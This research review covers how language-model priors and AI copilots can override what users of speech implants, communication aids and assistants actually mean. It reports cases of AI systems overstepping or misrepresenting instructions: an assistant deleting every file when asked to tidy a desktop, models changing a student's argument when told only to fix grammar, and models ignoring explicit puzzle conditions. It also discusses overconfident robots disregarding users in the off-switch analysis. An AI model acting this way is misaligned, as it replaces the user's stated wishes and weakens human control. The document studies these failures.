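*The ethics of speech ownership in the context of neural control*, an editorial (Freudenburg, Berezutskaya and Herbert, 2024), suggests that accuracy may matter more than speed for simple messages about care, while speed and fluency may matter more for opinions and emotions. That fits the joke but not the apology, which can be delayed a minute to get the words right. A single setting for "expressive" speech would therefore work badly for one of them.

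### Starting, guiding and stopping an utterance

Maslen and Rainey distinguish several kinds of control, and each makes different demands on an interface.

| Kind of control | What the user decides | What the interface needs |
|---|---|---|
| Executory control | Whether to say something, and what | A reliable start signal, or a way to tell attempted speech from private thought |
| Guidance control | How the words take shape as she speaks | Immediate feedback and a way to change course |
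| Veto control | Whether to stop | A fast stop signal that she rarely triggers by accident |

Sankaran and colleagues recommend a separate program that detects attempts to speak before any decoding begins. They cite a system that caught 98% of attempted words. They also suggest using an attempted hand movement as a command to start, because the same implant can distinguish it from attempted speech. Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues point out that a start signal can slow a conversation and interrupt its flow.

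Maslen and Rainey consider guidance the most important kind for speech, but van Stuijvenberg and colleagues found that designs for it were still largely conceptual. As one practical option, Sankaran and colleagues recommend letting users set how much weight the language model carries and how closely it adapts to their habits. The woman could lower the fusion weight to let "wake" through, but she would have to know in advance that her next sentence would be unusual, and she would get more errors in ordinary sentences while the weight was low.

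A veto works only if there is time to use it. In "Take me to the lake", the wrong word comes last, so her nephew hears it when she does. Text messages avoid this problem because the writer sees a draft before pressing send. When Maslen and Rainey made that comparison in 2020, they expected speech BCIs to have no draft stage. Harrell's text system has one, while systems that turn brain activity directly into sound have neither a draft stage nor an external language model. Maslen and Rainey's worry therefore applies most strongly to a device that combines instant speech with a powerful language model.

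Some messages justify a slower process, whatever the user's usual settings. Sankaran and colleagues give the example of legal testimony. Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues discuss consent to medical treatment, including decisions about whether to continue life support, where even a slight departure from what a patient meant could make the consent invalid. A second confirmation through a signal the language model can't rewrite, such as an eye movement, would help.

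Practice with a device can weaken ownership in another way. Rainey (2023), in *A gap between reasons for skilled use of BCI speech devices*, argues that a skilled user may choose words because the device handles them well. In an extreme case, she might deliberately attempt "Lettuce no watch youth ink" because it makes the loudspeaker produce a clear "Let us know what you think". In a more ordinary case, if the woman settles for "funeral" whenever she means "wake", the device's limits have partly determined what she says.

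### What users of communication aids want

Many people who can't speak use aids that turn typed text or selected symbols into speech. Typing with the eyes is slow and tiring, so good predictions can save users a lot of work. *Using Large Language Models to Accelerate Communication* (2023) describes a system that expands heavily abbreviated text into full phrases. Two people with ALS who typed with their eyes wrote 29% to 60% faster with it than with their usual methods.

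In *The less I type, the better*, Valencia, Cave and colleagues (2023) had 12 people try live suggestions that extended short replies, answered questions about their lives or asked for help. Participants thought AI phrases could save time and effort, but felt that the phrases should reflect their own style. *Stephanie Valencia Explores How Large Language Models Can Accommodate People with Disabilities* (Borgula, 2023) reports that participants found some suggestions too formal and worried about where their personal information would be stored. Bilingual users might want to mix Spanish and English in one sentence. *Me, Myself, and My Voice* (2026) reports a related worry that AI could make everyone who uses these aids sound alike.

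Training a model on one person's messages might solve the problem of style. Tobias Weinberg, who led the study of jokes and has used communication aids for more than a decade, tried this with his own messages. *I, Robot?* (Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, 2025) describes how he saved 19,764 messages over seven months, fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini on most of them, and then relied on the resulting model for three months. The program suggested a continuation after almost every word he typed, and he could accept all, part or none of it.

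He accepted suggestions in 153 of 6,564 messages (2.3%), most often taking a single word. In 114 of those 153 messages he took every word offered, which the researchers see as strong alignment with his intentions. But that count leaves out the messages in which he took nothing. While he helped a friend debug code, for example, he rejected everything in 66 of 68 messages, and during more than two hours at an airport he rejected all 130 suggestions.

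Some of the suggestions he accepted were very good. When he explained his research to a Venezuelan acquaintance in a mixture of Spanish and English, he typed only 8 of the sentence's 25 words, and the sentence was true and sounded like him. This resembles a case Maslen and Rainey imagined, in which a person's past authorship and endorsement make a predicted sentence that person's own. Another time, he accepted an accurate phrase about a study's methods that he had not planned to include. Over time, however, he noticed the model pulling conversations towards familiar patterns and vocabulary.

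Weinberg left swearing and dark humour out of the training data because he didn't trust the model to use them at the right moment and wanted to make those decisions himself. He had also begun to censor himself while the app was recording, and once switched to another app to complain about a neighbour. A personal model learns from what a person was willing to save, so it can give a misleading picture of that person.

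People often read Weinberg's screen as he typed, so they saw suggestions he had not accepted and sometimes took them for his words. One friend told him, "I am always thinking if you or AI is talking to me." A listener's doubts can weaken a person's authorship even when he wrote every word. The study covers one man who types fairly quickly on an ordinary phone keyboard. Someone who needs several seconds to pick each letter with her eyes might accept far more suggestions.

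### When a copilot helps to move

The same questions arise when the output is a movement. In shared control, a program called a copilot predicts what the user is trying to reach and helps her get there. *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025), by Johannes Lee and colleagues, describes a test of this with EEG. Four people, one with paralysed legs, steered a cursor by attempting or making movements that the system could tell apart. They had 24 seconds to reach one of eight targets around a circle and stay on it for half a second. The copilot made the paralysed participant's cursor control 3.9 times better.

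The participants also used a robotic arm to pick up a block and put it on a cross. With the copilot, a camera located the blocks and crosses, and the arm automatically picked up or put down a block when it came within 2.54 centimetres of a suitable block or cross.

| Participants | Successes without copilot | Successes with copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Participant with paralysis | 0 of 32 | 10 of 32 |
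| Three participants without paralysis | 25 of 80 | 63 of 80 |

The paralysed participant could not complete this task without help, so the participant had very little control for the copilot to take away. This is the strongest form of Sankaran and colleagues' argument. However, the researchers chose people whose brain signals suited the system, and two others with paralysis did not control it well enough in a one-day trial to continue.

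Maslen and Rainey would object less to such departures in movement than in speech. They argue that people usually have a clear goal when they move and don't much mind how they reach it. That is a reason to let a copilot handle the path or the grip, but not to let it choose the goal. *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface* notes that highly automatic systems can outperform direct control by brain signals, but that users have preferred to keep more control.

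### A target the copilot does not expect

The camera software in Lee's study searched for two kinds of object, "small cube" and "cross". If a participant had wanted to put a block on the bare table between two crosses, the copilot's rule would have kept the arm holding the block until it reached a cross. Like a speech implant with a 50-word vocabulary, the copilot gave any goal outside its list a probability of zero. The researchers say the software can recognise other objects, but adding more would also give the arm more chances to pick up one object on its way to another.

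The copilot sometimes guessed wrong even among the expected goals. In four early trials with the paralysed participant, the arm had to be close to an object before the copilot would act, and that object also had to score best on a measure combining distance and direction of movement. Twice the arm reached a cross but did not put the block down, causing delays of about 18 and 11 seconds. Once it passed over the correct block and picked up a wrong one. These errors resemble regressions, because a simpler rule based on position, which the researchers used in the remaining trials, would have done what the participant wanted.

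A copilot can also be slow to follow a change of mind. In *Stabilization-Responsiveness Trade-offs in Continuous Shared-Control for Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Saussus, Song and colleagues tested a system on macaques with brain implants. It combined each new command with a prior based on recent movement, weighting the two according to its confidence. This nearly eliminated failures when the monkeys had to steer around obstacles. But when the goal changed suddenly, the prior made the movement lag. Resetting the prior brought performance back to normal.

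A simplified version with a fixed balance shows why. Suppose a wheelchair's direction is 80% its previous direction and 20% the latest command, with left as −1 and right as +1. The chair is going left when a stray signal for "right" arrives. The direction changes only from −1 to −0.6, so the chair correctly keeps going left. But if the user wants to go right, the chair still keeps going left for three updates and turns right on the fourth. At the first update, the system can't distinguish the two cases. Any setting that ignores more noise will also take longer to respond to the user.

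Resetting the prior helps only if something indicates that the goal has changed. A user could have a separate command for this, much as Harrell can clear the earlier sentences that his language model uses as context. Another approach adjusts the amount of help to the quality of the signal. Robohub's *Long-term control of brain-computer interfaces by users with locked-in syndrome* describes a system that did this for one person over a year, estimating her performance from how long each command took. She gets less help when she doesn't need it, but the prior is strongest on bad days, when she has the most trouble overriding it.

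### Obeying orders or inferring preferences

*Should Robots Be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) covers a general version of this choice, comparing a robot that follows each order with one that treats orders as evidence of what a person wants. Milli and colleagues prove that the second robot can do better if people sometimes give orders that don't serve their own preferences. The proof assumes that the robot has an accurate model of the person.

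Suppose the woman has a robotic arm that brings her tea or coffee. She wants tea on 90% of days, and on 20% of days she selects the wrong drink by accident. An obedient arm is right 80% of the time. When she orders coffee, there are two explanations:

- She wants coffee and selected it correctly: 10% × 80% = 8% of all days.
- She wants tea and made a mistake: 90% × 20% = 18% of all days.

A coffee order is therefore probably a mistake, so an arm that infers her preference will always bring tea. It is right 90% of the time, but she never gets coffee. If she orders coffee again and her mistakes are independent, the odds become 16 to 9 in favour of coffee, and the arm should then bring it.

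The next table shows single orders. In the second and third rows, the arm still uses the original figures, but they are wrong. The last column is for an arm that asks a question whenever she orders coffee, and we assume she always answers correctly.

| What is true of her | Obeys | Infers | Asks about coffee orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants tea 90% of the time, 20% mistakes | 80% | 90% | 98% |
| Wants tea 50% of the time, 20% mistakes | 80% | 50% | 90% |
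| Wants tea 90% of the time, 2% mistakes | 98% | 90% | 99.8% |

In this example, inferring what she wants works better than obeying her only if her tastes are more predictable than her orders are reliable. An arm that misjudges how predictable her tastes are or how reliable her orders are can do worse than one that always obeys. Milli and colleagues also studied robots that were wrong about what people care about or how rational people are. They suggest that robots should decide when to obey but err on the side of obedience.

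Asking does best in every row, but the arm has to ask on 26%, 50% and 12% of days respectively. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2017) explain the value of deferring to a person in *The Off-Switch Game*. A robot can act, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide whether to switch it off. Let U be the value of the action to that person, with zero for doing nothing. If she knows U and always decides correctly, then:

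average of max(U, 0) ≥ max(average of U, 0)

When the person allows good actions and stops bad ones, deferring to her is never worse than the best the robot can do alone. It is better whenever the robot can't rule out being wrong about which choice is best.

After a coffee order, the arm puts the probability that she wants tea at 18/26, or 69%. If the right drink is worth 1, the wrong one −1 and no drink 0, bringing tea without asking is worth 0.69 − 0.31 = 0.38 on average. Offering tea and letting her refuse it is worth 0.69. If she sometimes answers wrongly, her error rate is subtracted from 0.69, so offering is still better as long as she is wrong less than 31% of the time. Answering also takes her some effort, which could outweigh the benefit if the choice is trivial.

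A robot that is certain what its user wants gains nothing by asking, and if it calculates that the user might answer wrongly, it has a reason to ignore them. Overconfidence is therefore dangerous even in a system designed to defer. A decoder that scores "lake" far above every alternative will say the word without checking, just as a robotic arm that is certain the user wants tea will bring it.

Both arguments also treat her preference as fixed before the robot acts. The experiments on writing suggest that this isn't always true. If she wants coffee only slightly more than tea, asking "Would you like tea?" might change her mind. Asking "Tea or coffee?" would probably influence her less.

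## Do AI assistants replace unusual instructions with familiar ones?

AI assistants sometimes replace an unusual instruction with a familiar one, even when the original instruction is clear. The clearest demonstrations use altered versions of well-known puzzles and pictures, where models often give the answer to the familiar version. In more ordinary use, models asked only to correct grammar have changed the writer's argument. How often this happens in everyday requests is much less certain.

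### How a clear request can still get lost

Suppose the woman asks an assistant to write to her dead friend's family and adds, "Don't say I'm sorry for their loss", because her friend hated the phrase. The draft begins "I am so sorry for your loss". Most condolence notes contain a similar phrase, so the model's prior may have overridden her instruction, much as her implant's prior replaced "wake" with "lake".

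The implant's error was easier to justify, because its signal favoured the right word by only 4 to 1 and the prior favoured "lake" by 50 to 1. Typed words are much stronger evidence. If she types "wake" when she means "lake" only once in 1,000 times, the typed word favours "wake" by 999 to 1. Combined with the prior, that gives odds of about 20 to 1 for "wake". An assistant that reads "wake" as "lake" is therefore giving her words too little weight.

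Written requests are usually less clear about the goal behind the words, so an assistant has to rely on expectations to infer it. An assistant can also ask a question or explain its choice, which most decoders can't do.

There are three likely explanations for the unwanted phrase:

- Misreading: the model missed the word "don't".
- Habit: the model registered the instruction but produced the usual phrase anyway.
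- Judgement: the model inferred that the family would expect the phrase and that she would want it included.

The draft looks the same in each case, but two simple checks can help to distinguish them.

| Cause | If asked to restate the instruction | If told that the instruction is deliberate |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading | Gets it wrong | May improve, because the reminder draws attention to it |
| Habit | Gets it right | Improves little |
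| Judgement | Gets it right | Follows it |

Researchers can also remove whatever makes the task look familiar. If the model then follows the instruction, the familiar pattern probably caused the earlier failure. None of these checks is conclusive, because causes can combine and a model's account of its reasoning may not match how it produced the answer.

### Altered puzzles

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, tested models on 164 maths problems and puzzles that resembled well-known ones but had a changed condition. A famous puzzle asks how many rabbits a breeding pair will produce, and the answer follows the Fibonacci sequence. In the altered version the rabbits are "permanently infertile", so their number never changes. One model treated them as "temporarily infertile" and went back to the Fibonacci sequence. Another puzzle included a statement that it was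 not the Tower of Hanoi, a classic problem about moving discs between pegs, and a model dismissed the statement as a typing error.

To separate misreading from other causes of error, the researchers had a language model read the first 15 paragraphs of each answer and judge whether the answering model had understood the stated conditions. They then calculated accuracy for only the answers where it had. The table shows puzzle results for four pairs of models. Each pair has one model that answers directly and one reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering.

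| Model | Took in the conditions | Correct when it had | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, direct | 84% | 74% | 68% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 96% | 38% | 37% |
| DeepSeek V3, direct | 80% | 66% | 54% |
| DeepSeek R1, reasoning | 97% | 52% | 51% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, direct | 89% | 80% | 73% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning | 80% | 66% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, direct | 94% | 70% | 66% |
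| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | 94% | 69% | 66% |

With reasoning, Qwen read the conditions correctly more often but solved far fewer puzzles, so misreading can't be the main cause of its errors. The middle column may overstate how well the direct models did. Their answers are shorter, so the judging model may have seen the final answer and classed a wrong one as a misreading, which would remove it from the calculation. The last column doesn't depend on that judgement and still shows a large drop for Qwen and Claude.

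The researchers also tested whether the models were simply treating unusual instructions as mistakes. Qwen with reasoning solved 30% of the altered competition maths problems, compared with 73% of the originals. When the prompt stated that the problem contained no typing errors and that the model must follow the instructions, accuracy rose to between 36% and 43%, depending on the wording. If treating the changes as mistakes explained the whole gap, accuracy should have risen more, so habit probably played a part. But some of the gap may instead come from training, because the training data could have included the original problems and their solutions.

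Cutting the reasoning short helped more with the altered problems, raising accuracy from 30% to 51%, but it lowered accuracy on the originals from 73% to 29%. As with a decoder's fusion weight, the setting that worked best for unusual cases worked poorly for ordinary ones.

All these models date from 2024 or 2025, and earlier research suggests that newer ones may not fail in the same way. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) describes a public contest to find tasks on which larger language models did worse than smaller ones. It identifies four likely causes, including "strong prior", in which a model uses memorised information instead of following the instructions in its prompt. But *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that on six of the eleven winning tasks, performance improved again once models became large enough. With one worked example in the prompt, none of the tasks showed a steady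 decline as models grew.

More recent evidence comes from *The Riddle Riddle* (2026), which describes a test of nine models on genuine riddles and on plain questions written to sound like riddles. Here is an invented pair in the same style:

- A man asks a barman for water. The barman points a gun at him, and the man says thank you. Why? (He had hiccups, and the fright cured them.)
- A man asks a barman for water. The barman gives him a glass, and the man says thank you. Why? (He wanted water.)

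The models looked for a trick in 83% of the genuine riddles and 50% of the plain questions, so they adjusted to the content, but the familiar format still often misled them. But someone who writes a question like a riddle may well want a clever answer, so looking for a trick could be a reasonable reading of intent. The result shows that familiar formats still influenced models in 2026, but not that those models would ignore a condition as explicit as "permanently infertile".

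### Extra legs and missing stripes

Pictures provide a cleaner test because the number of legs on a pictured animal doesn't depend on what the user wants. A wrong count is therefore unlikely to result from a judgement about intent.

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, altered pictures of familiar things, such as giving a bird a third leg or an Adidas logo a fourth stripe. Five models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic answered every question about the unaltered versions correctly. On the altered pictures, they were right 17% of the time, and 76% of their answers matched the unaltered version. When an animal had an extra leg, the models counted its legs correctly 2% of the time.

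The models' image-processing components had apparently detected the extra legs, since a simple classifier trained on the output of such components got the leg counts right 95% of the time. Removing the background from the pictures raised the five models' average accuracy to 38% and more than halved the share of usual answers, to 35%. Both results suggest that a familiar scene led the models to give a remembered answer instead of using what was in the picture. Asking the models to check their answers made little difference.

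Later models made the same kind of mistake. *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 counted the legs correctly on only 4.6% of Vo and colleagues' altered animals and gave the usual number 94.1% of the time.

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Sonnet 5, on a new set of 554 pairs of normal and altered pictures. The models averaged 91.6% accuracy on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. People who saw each picture for only a few seconds scored 98.9% and 97.5%. In 77% of their errors on altered pictures, the models gave the usual number, far more often than if they had simply been bad at counting.

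Sonnet 5 had the highest score of any model on the normal pictures, 96.9%, but got only 47.5% of the altered ones right. Its score on the normal pictures doesn't reveal the problem, because a remembered answer to those is also correct.

The models gave the usual number more often when the researchers had removed something, such as a dog's fourth leg (64–67% of cases), than when they had added something (22–36%). Someone who asks an assistant to write a lost-dog notice from a photo of a three-legged dog could therefore get one that doesn't mention the missing leg, the most useful detail for identifying the dog. Models may do better with photos of real three-legged dogs than with the edited pictures, since their training data probably included some.

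Average accuracy rose by 4.3 points when the models were warned that some images were altered and told to count only what they saw. The main results are for models with reasoning switched off. Switching it on in four of the open models added 3.8 points.

The problem persisted in models released in 2026, though stronger models have come out since. The scores of 17% in 2025 and about 50% in 2026 don't show that models improved, because the two studies used different pictures and Alzahrani and colleagues' main test offered four possible answers.

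There is less evidence about image generators. Vo and colleagues mention that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash often drew the usual four rings when asked for an Audi with five in its logo, but they give no count. Alzahrani and colleagues made all their altered pictures with a newer Google model, Nano Banana, and had it retry when a picture failed their checks. The newer model can therefore draw many unusual things, but the finished set doesn't show how often it succeeded on the first attempt.

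### Edits that change the argument

Tests that use puzzles and five-legged dogs are designed to expose models' errors. Editing is a more ordinary task, where the model might overwrite the text that serves as evidence of what the writer meant.

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) used 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT. Each student had revised their essay after receiving expert comments. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. In some cases they asked the models for a general revision, and in others for only minimal edits or grammar corrections.

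One student argued that America might not be ready for self-driving cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". When asked to correct the grammar, Claude Haiku wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". The edit reversed the student's reason but kept the conclusion, so the sentence no longer made sense. It also removed "perhaps".

The researchers compared the meaning of whole essays by converting each into an embedding. The students' revisions moved the embeddings by small amounts in different directions. The models' revisions moved them much further and mostly in the same direction, even when the models were told to make minimal edits.

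Embeddings also respond to style, so some of that movement may reflect more formal wording rather than a changed argument. If an expert's comment asked for a stronger claim and the instruction was only to correct grammar, a model might also have followed the comment. It would then have been resolving conflicting requests rather than showing a habit. That can't explain the reversed sentence, though, unless an expert had told the student to argue the opposite.

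*Voice Under Revision* (2026), a study of AI editing of personal stories, raises the possibility that such shifts depend on how the researcher words the prompt. Abdulhai and colleagues found similar shifts with several instructions and with models from three companies, so the wording of a single prompt probably doesn't explain their result. But all three models were smaller, cheaper ones, and the companies' best models might edit more carefully.

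The same team also asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and let a random 55 use GPT-4o mini however they liked. Those who used it extensively produced nearly 70% more essays that took no side. They were also more likely to say their essay was less creative and not in their own voice. Nobody had set this model up to favour a position, unlike the models in the opinion experiments with biased suggestions, so the shift towards neutrality may come from its ordinary prior.

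However, the participants chose how much to use the model. Twenty-eight of the 55 generated little or no text with it, including 12 who refused to generate any. People without a firm opinion may have been happier to let it write the essay, and they would probably have written more neutral essays anyway. The experiment with student essays is stronger evidence, because the researchers could compare two revisions of the same draft.

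The third part of the study compared AI-generated and human reviews of papers submitted to a major AI conference. The AI-generated reviews gave scores about a point higher on average and put less weight on clarity and significance. Again, reviewers who have AI write their reviews may differ from those who don't, so the models may not account for the whole difference.

### When instructions leave gaps

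Most requests leave something out, and an assistant that acts on its own has to fill the gap before it can finish. An earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. The user probably wanted tidy folders but didn't say so.

When a request is vague, an assistant can ask what the person means, state an assumption and carry on, or carry on without mentioning that anything was unclear. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) uses these categories to classify how research agents, which search for information and write long reports, respond to such requests. A person can more easily catch and object to a wrong assumption if the assistant states it. If the woman asks for a report on "the best care homes" and the agent silently takes "best" to mean cheapest, she may get a well-written report and never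 learn that it answers a different question.

Coding agents face many such gaps, because a client rarely specifies everything a program must do. In *SWE-Clar* (2026), a coding agent receives incomplete requirements and can question a simulated client before writing any software. Another model checks the client's answers for accuracy and stops the client from revealing more than the agent asked about. The agent gets one score for whether its software passes the tests and another for how well it answers questions about the requirements. Comparing the two scores can show whether an agent misunderstood the client or understood but wrote bad code.

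*ClarEval* (2026) describes a related test, in which researchers make clear coding problems ambiguous. Both tests tell the agent to clarify what is missing, and ClarEval's instructions add "Do not guess the user's intent if it is unclear". They therefore measure how well an agent asks questions when told to, but not how often it would guess without asking in ordinary work.

Asking more often isn't always better. *CLEAT* (2026) describes a method for training agents to ask useful questions. On a set of vague and complete instructions, the trained agent asked questions about 85.6% of the vague ones and chose correctly between asking and answering on 83.95% of all the instructions. The study reports that methods with similar rates of asking about vague instructions can differ substantially on the second measure, which also counts unnecessary questions about complete instructions as errors.

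| Agent | Asks about vague requests | Asks about complete requests | Right choice overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks every time | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 50% |
| Asks often | 43 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 63% |
| Asks selectively | 43 of 50 | 9 of 50 | 84% |

The last two agents catch the same number of vague requests, but one asks 30 needless questions and the other asks 9. Needless questions take time, and someone who gets many of them may start approving whatever the agent proposes, so that even a necessary question offers little protection.

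The formal case for deferring to a person also allows for the effort of answering. In the simplest version, an assistant should ask when

chance of a wrong guess × cost of a wrong guess > cost of asking

If a question takes the woman one minute and a wrong report wastes 30 minutes, the assistant should ask whenever its guess has more than a 1 in 30 chance of being wrong. If she could fix the mistake in two minutes, it should ask only when that chance is above one half. Deleting files can be impossible to undo, so even a small doubt would justify a question. As with the robotic arm, an overconfident assistant would ask too rarely.

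### What developers tell their models to do

Companies publish rules about when a model may look beyond a person's words. OpenAI's October 2026 Model Spec makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation of its five values. The company describes this faithfulness as "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them" (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026).

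On its own, that aim could excuse a good deal of overwriting, but OpenAI treats instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what a person wants. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), preferences a model infers from context may never override explicit instructions of equal or higher rank. Even if the woman's earlier condolence notes all said "sorry for your loss", the model should leave the phrase out of this one. It also shouldn't assume she wants to avoid the phrase in future, because under the Spec, models shouldn't treat a one-off request as a lasting preference unless the user says so.

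A passage quoted by Mowshowitz warns that a model following instructions only literally is least useful in situations the user didn't foresee, while one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" substitutes its own judgement for theirs. The Spec calls for the model to state its assumption or ask when something is unclear, sensitive or costly. KIberblick describes the Spec's example of an agent that pays invoices automatically but checks with the user if a supplier's bank details have changed.

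Almost anyone would check in that case. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have similarly obvious answers, so they don't show what the model should do when the choice is difficult. He also notes that users can now override the rule about controlling side effects.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude instead asks it to look for the most plausible interpretation of a request. Both companies' rules should give the same result for the condolence note, since someone who forbids a phrase most plausibly doesn't want it. The results could differ when an instruction is explicit but odd. OpenAI's rule puts the instruction above any inferred preference, while looking for the most plausible reading leaves more room for the assistant's expectations, which fit unusual requests badly. But Anthropic's approach may handle real mistakes better, such as a request to invite guests for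 31 June. Mowshowitz describes a broader contrast between OpenAI's rules of action and Anthropic's emphasis on character.

These rules mainly tell a model what to do when it has reason to think that a person means something else. They do less to prevent habitual responses, because a model that automatically writes "sorry for your loss" may never have compared the instruction with an alternative. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes the company's tests of how well models followed an earlier version. That version also covered honesty, risky topics and style, so a good overall score could hide poor results on unusual instructions.

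## How can faithfulness and user correction be measured?

Researchers can measure faithfulness by establishing what a person means, then changing the evidence, the prior or the message to see how the output changes. They need several measures, because a decoder can score well on average by getting only ordinary messages right, and a flawed test can also produce a good score. User correction needs separate measures because errors that users catch take time to correct, while errors they miss change what other people think they said.

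### Remove the evidence

Replacing a person's brain signal with random noise shows how much of a decoder's score depends on that signal. Several EEG systems scored just as well on noise, which means they weren't using the signal. Yang and colleagues also list shuffled input as a control, where the decoder gets a real recording that doesn't match the sentence. This is often the fairer comparison, because noise doesn't resemble brain activity and a decoder may behave strangely on input unlike any it was trained on.

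The decoder that chose only between "lake" and "wake" would fail this test because it always outputs "lake", so it would be right 98% of the time on noise too. But a decoder with thousands of possible sentences would do badly on noise, so it would pass even if it turned every "wake" into "lake". The test can show that a system uses the evidence, but not that it uses enough of it when a message is unusual.

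Noise tests are easier to interpret when the decoder chooses from a fixed list. In their audit of MEG decoders, Zhang and colleagues argue that written text is a poor basis for tracing where information came from, because the signal, the prior and the scoring method all affect the result. A fixed list has a known chance level, and researchers can see which wrong option the decoder chose. In their English test, 95.7% of the wrong first choices were clips from a different sentence. When the researchers limited the list to clips from the right sentence, accuracy rose from 44% to 88%, so the decoder's main difficulty was identifying the sentence. The drawback is that a real conversation has no such list.

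Researchers can test whether an assistant follows an unusual detail in a request by removing only that detail and comparing the results. They could request a condolence note several times with the instruction "Don't say I'm sorry for their loss" and several times without it, since an assistant's answers vary from one attempt to the next. If the phrase appears equally often in both sets of drafts, the instruction had no effect.

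### Remove the prior

The opposite test sets the fusion weight to zero and decodes from the evidence alone. Everything else should stay the same, as it did when Zhang and Liu varied the weight, so that any change in the output must come from the prior. Comparing two separately built systems gives weaker evidence of the prior's effect, because the systems may differ in other ways.

Error rates from before and after the language model must also use the same unit to be comparable. For participant T12's silent speech, He and colleagues report that 20.9% of phonemes were wrong before the language model and 24.7% of words were wrong after it. One wrong phoneme is enough to make a whole word wrong, so the higher second figure doesn't mean that the model made the output worse.

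An AI assistant's prior expectations are not a separate component that can be switched off. The closest substitutes are to remove whatever makes a task look familiar, as researchers did when they removed the backgrounds from altered pictures, or to ask the assistant to restate the request.

### Count repairs and regressions separately

If researchers save the output with and without the prior, they can count how many answers it corrected and how many it spoiled. Zhang and Liu relate these counts to accuracy as follows:

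change in accuracy = (repairs − regressions) ÷ number of cases

Only answers that were right on the evidence alone can regress, so the regression rate should be calculated as a share of those answers, not of all cases. The counts from their English recordings give these results under the two calculations.

| Prior | Gain in accuracy | Right answers overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier brain activity | 14.4 points | 0.2% |
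| Language model with true preceding words | 11.2 points | 8.0% |
| Language model with decoder's guesses | 1.3 points | 3.8% |

Given the true words, the language model repaired slightly more errors than the earlier brain activity did. Its net gain was smaller only because it also overturned about 50 times as many right answers. Reporting only the net gain would hide this difference and make the language model seem to work the same way, only slightly less well.

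These counts weight all regressions equally, whether the prior changed "the" to "a" or "wake" to "lake". They also leave out damage to answers that were already wrong, such as the change from "wabe" to "lake". They require a known right answer, which is rarely available outside the laboratory. He and colleagues say that researchers have not yet established how often language models shift a user's intended content in real use.

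The method also works well for assistants that edit text, because the edit can be compared with the original. A researcher can count the mistakes an edit fixed and the correct statements it changed. The method works less well when an assistant writes something new, because there is no version based on the evidence alone to compare it with.

### Report accuracy by how expected the message was

Yang and colleagues point out that a system that favours common words can score well overall while rarely recovering uncommon ones. One remedy they mention is a balanced measure, which gives each kind of message equal weight. In the lake and wake example, adding the prior raised ordinary accuracy from 80% to 98% but lowered balanced accuracy from 80% to 50%, the average of 100% for the lake and 0% for the wake.

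Most decoders handle too many sentences to score each one separately. Researchers could instead use a language model to estimate how probable each intended sentence was, given the conversation so far, and report accuracy separately for the most and least probable groups. Comparisons between decoders should use the same language model. Researchers should also report each group's accuracy on the evidence alone, without the prior, because some errors may have another cause, such as unusual names being hard to read from a brain signal.

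The main practical difficulty is collecting enough unusual messages. Even if a decoder gets all 20 unusual messages in a test right, its true failure rate on such messages could be as high as 14% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). Unusual messages are rare in ordinary conversation, so researchers have to add some deliberately, and the test's overall average then no longer reflects everyday use. Tests of assistants have the same problem because they need clear requests that most people would never make.

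### Score meaning as well as words

Word error rate can penalise a harmless paraphrase, while scores for similar meaning can miss a changed name, relation or negation, as Yang and colleagues warn. A comprehension test is more direct. In their fMRI study of people listening to stories, Tang and colleagues showed independent readers only the decoder's version of a story, then asked them questions about the story. For the woman's sentence, the question might be "Where does she want to go?" A reader shown "Drive me to the wake" would answer correctly, but one shown "Take me to the lake" would not.

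Comprehension questions catch only the errors they ask about, so researchers should write them before seeing any output and ask about unusual details. They should also test the questions on people who haven't read the text, because readers have expectations too and may guess an ordinary answer. The questions can still miss tone and wording. "I'm sorry for any hurt I may have caused" would pass a question about whether she apologised, but fail one about what she admitted.

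For an assistant, the equivalent is a checklist of everything the person asked for. The condolence note might need to name the friend, mention the fishing trip and leave out "sorry for your loss". A note that included that phrase could still get a high score for general quality.

### The message-passing test

The clearest test of who wrote a message comes from a dispute about human helpers. In facilitated communication, a facilitator supports the hand, wrist, elbow or shoulder of a disabled person pointing to letters. Advocates said it revealed unsuspected literacy in people who spoke little or not at all. To test this, researchers showed the disabled person something the facilitator couldn't see and asked them to type what it was.

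Wheeler, Jacobson and colleagues (1993), in *An experimental assessment of facilitated communication*, studied the 12 most competent users of the method at an autism programme in New York State, along with nine of their facilitators. The users had to name pictures of familiar objects in three conditions:

- The user typed with a facilitator who couldn't see the picture.
- The user typed without physical help.
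- The user and the facilitator each saw a picture, which might be the same or different.

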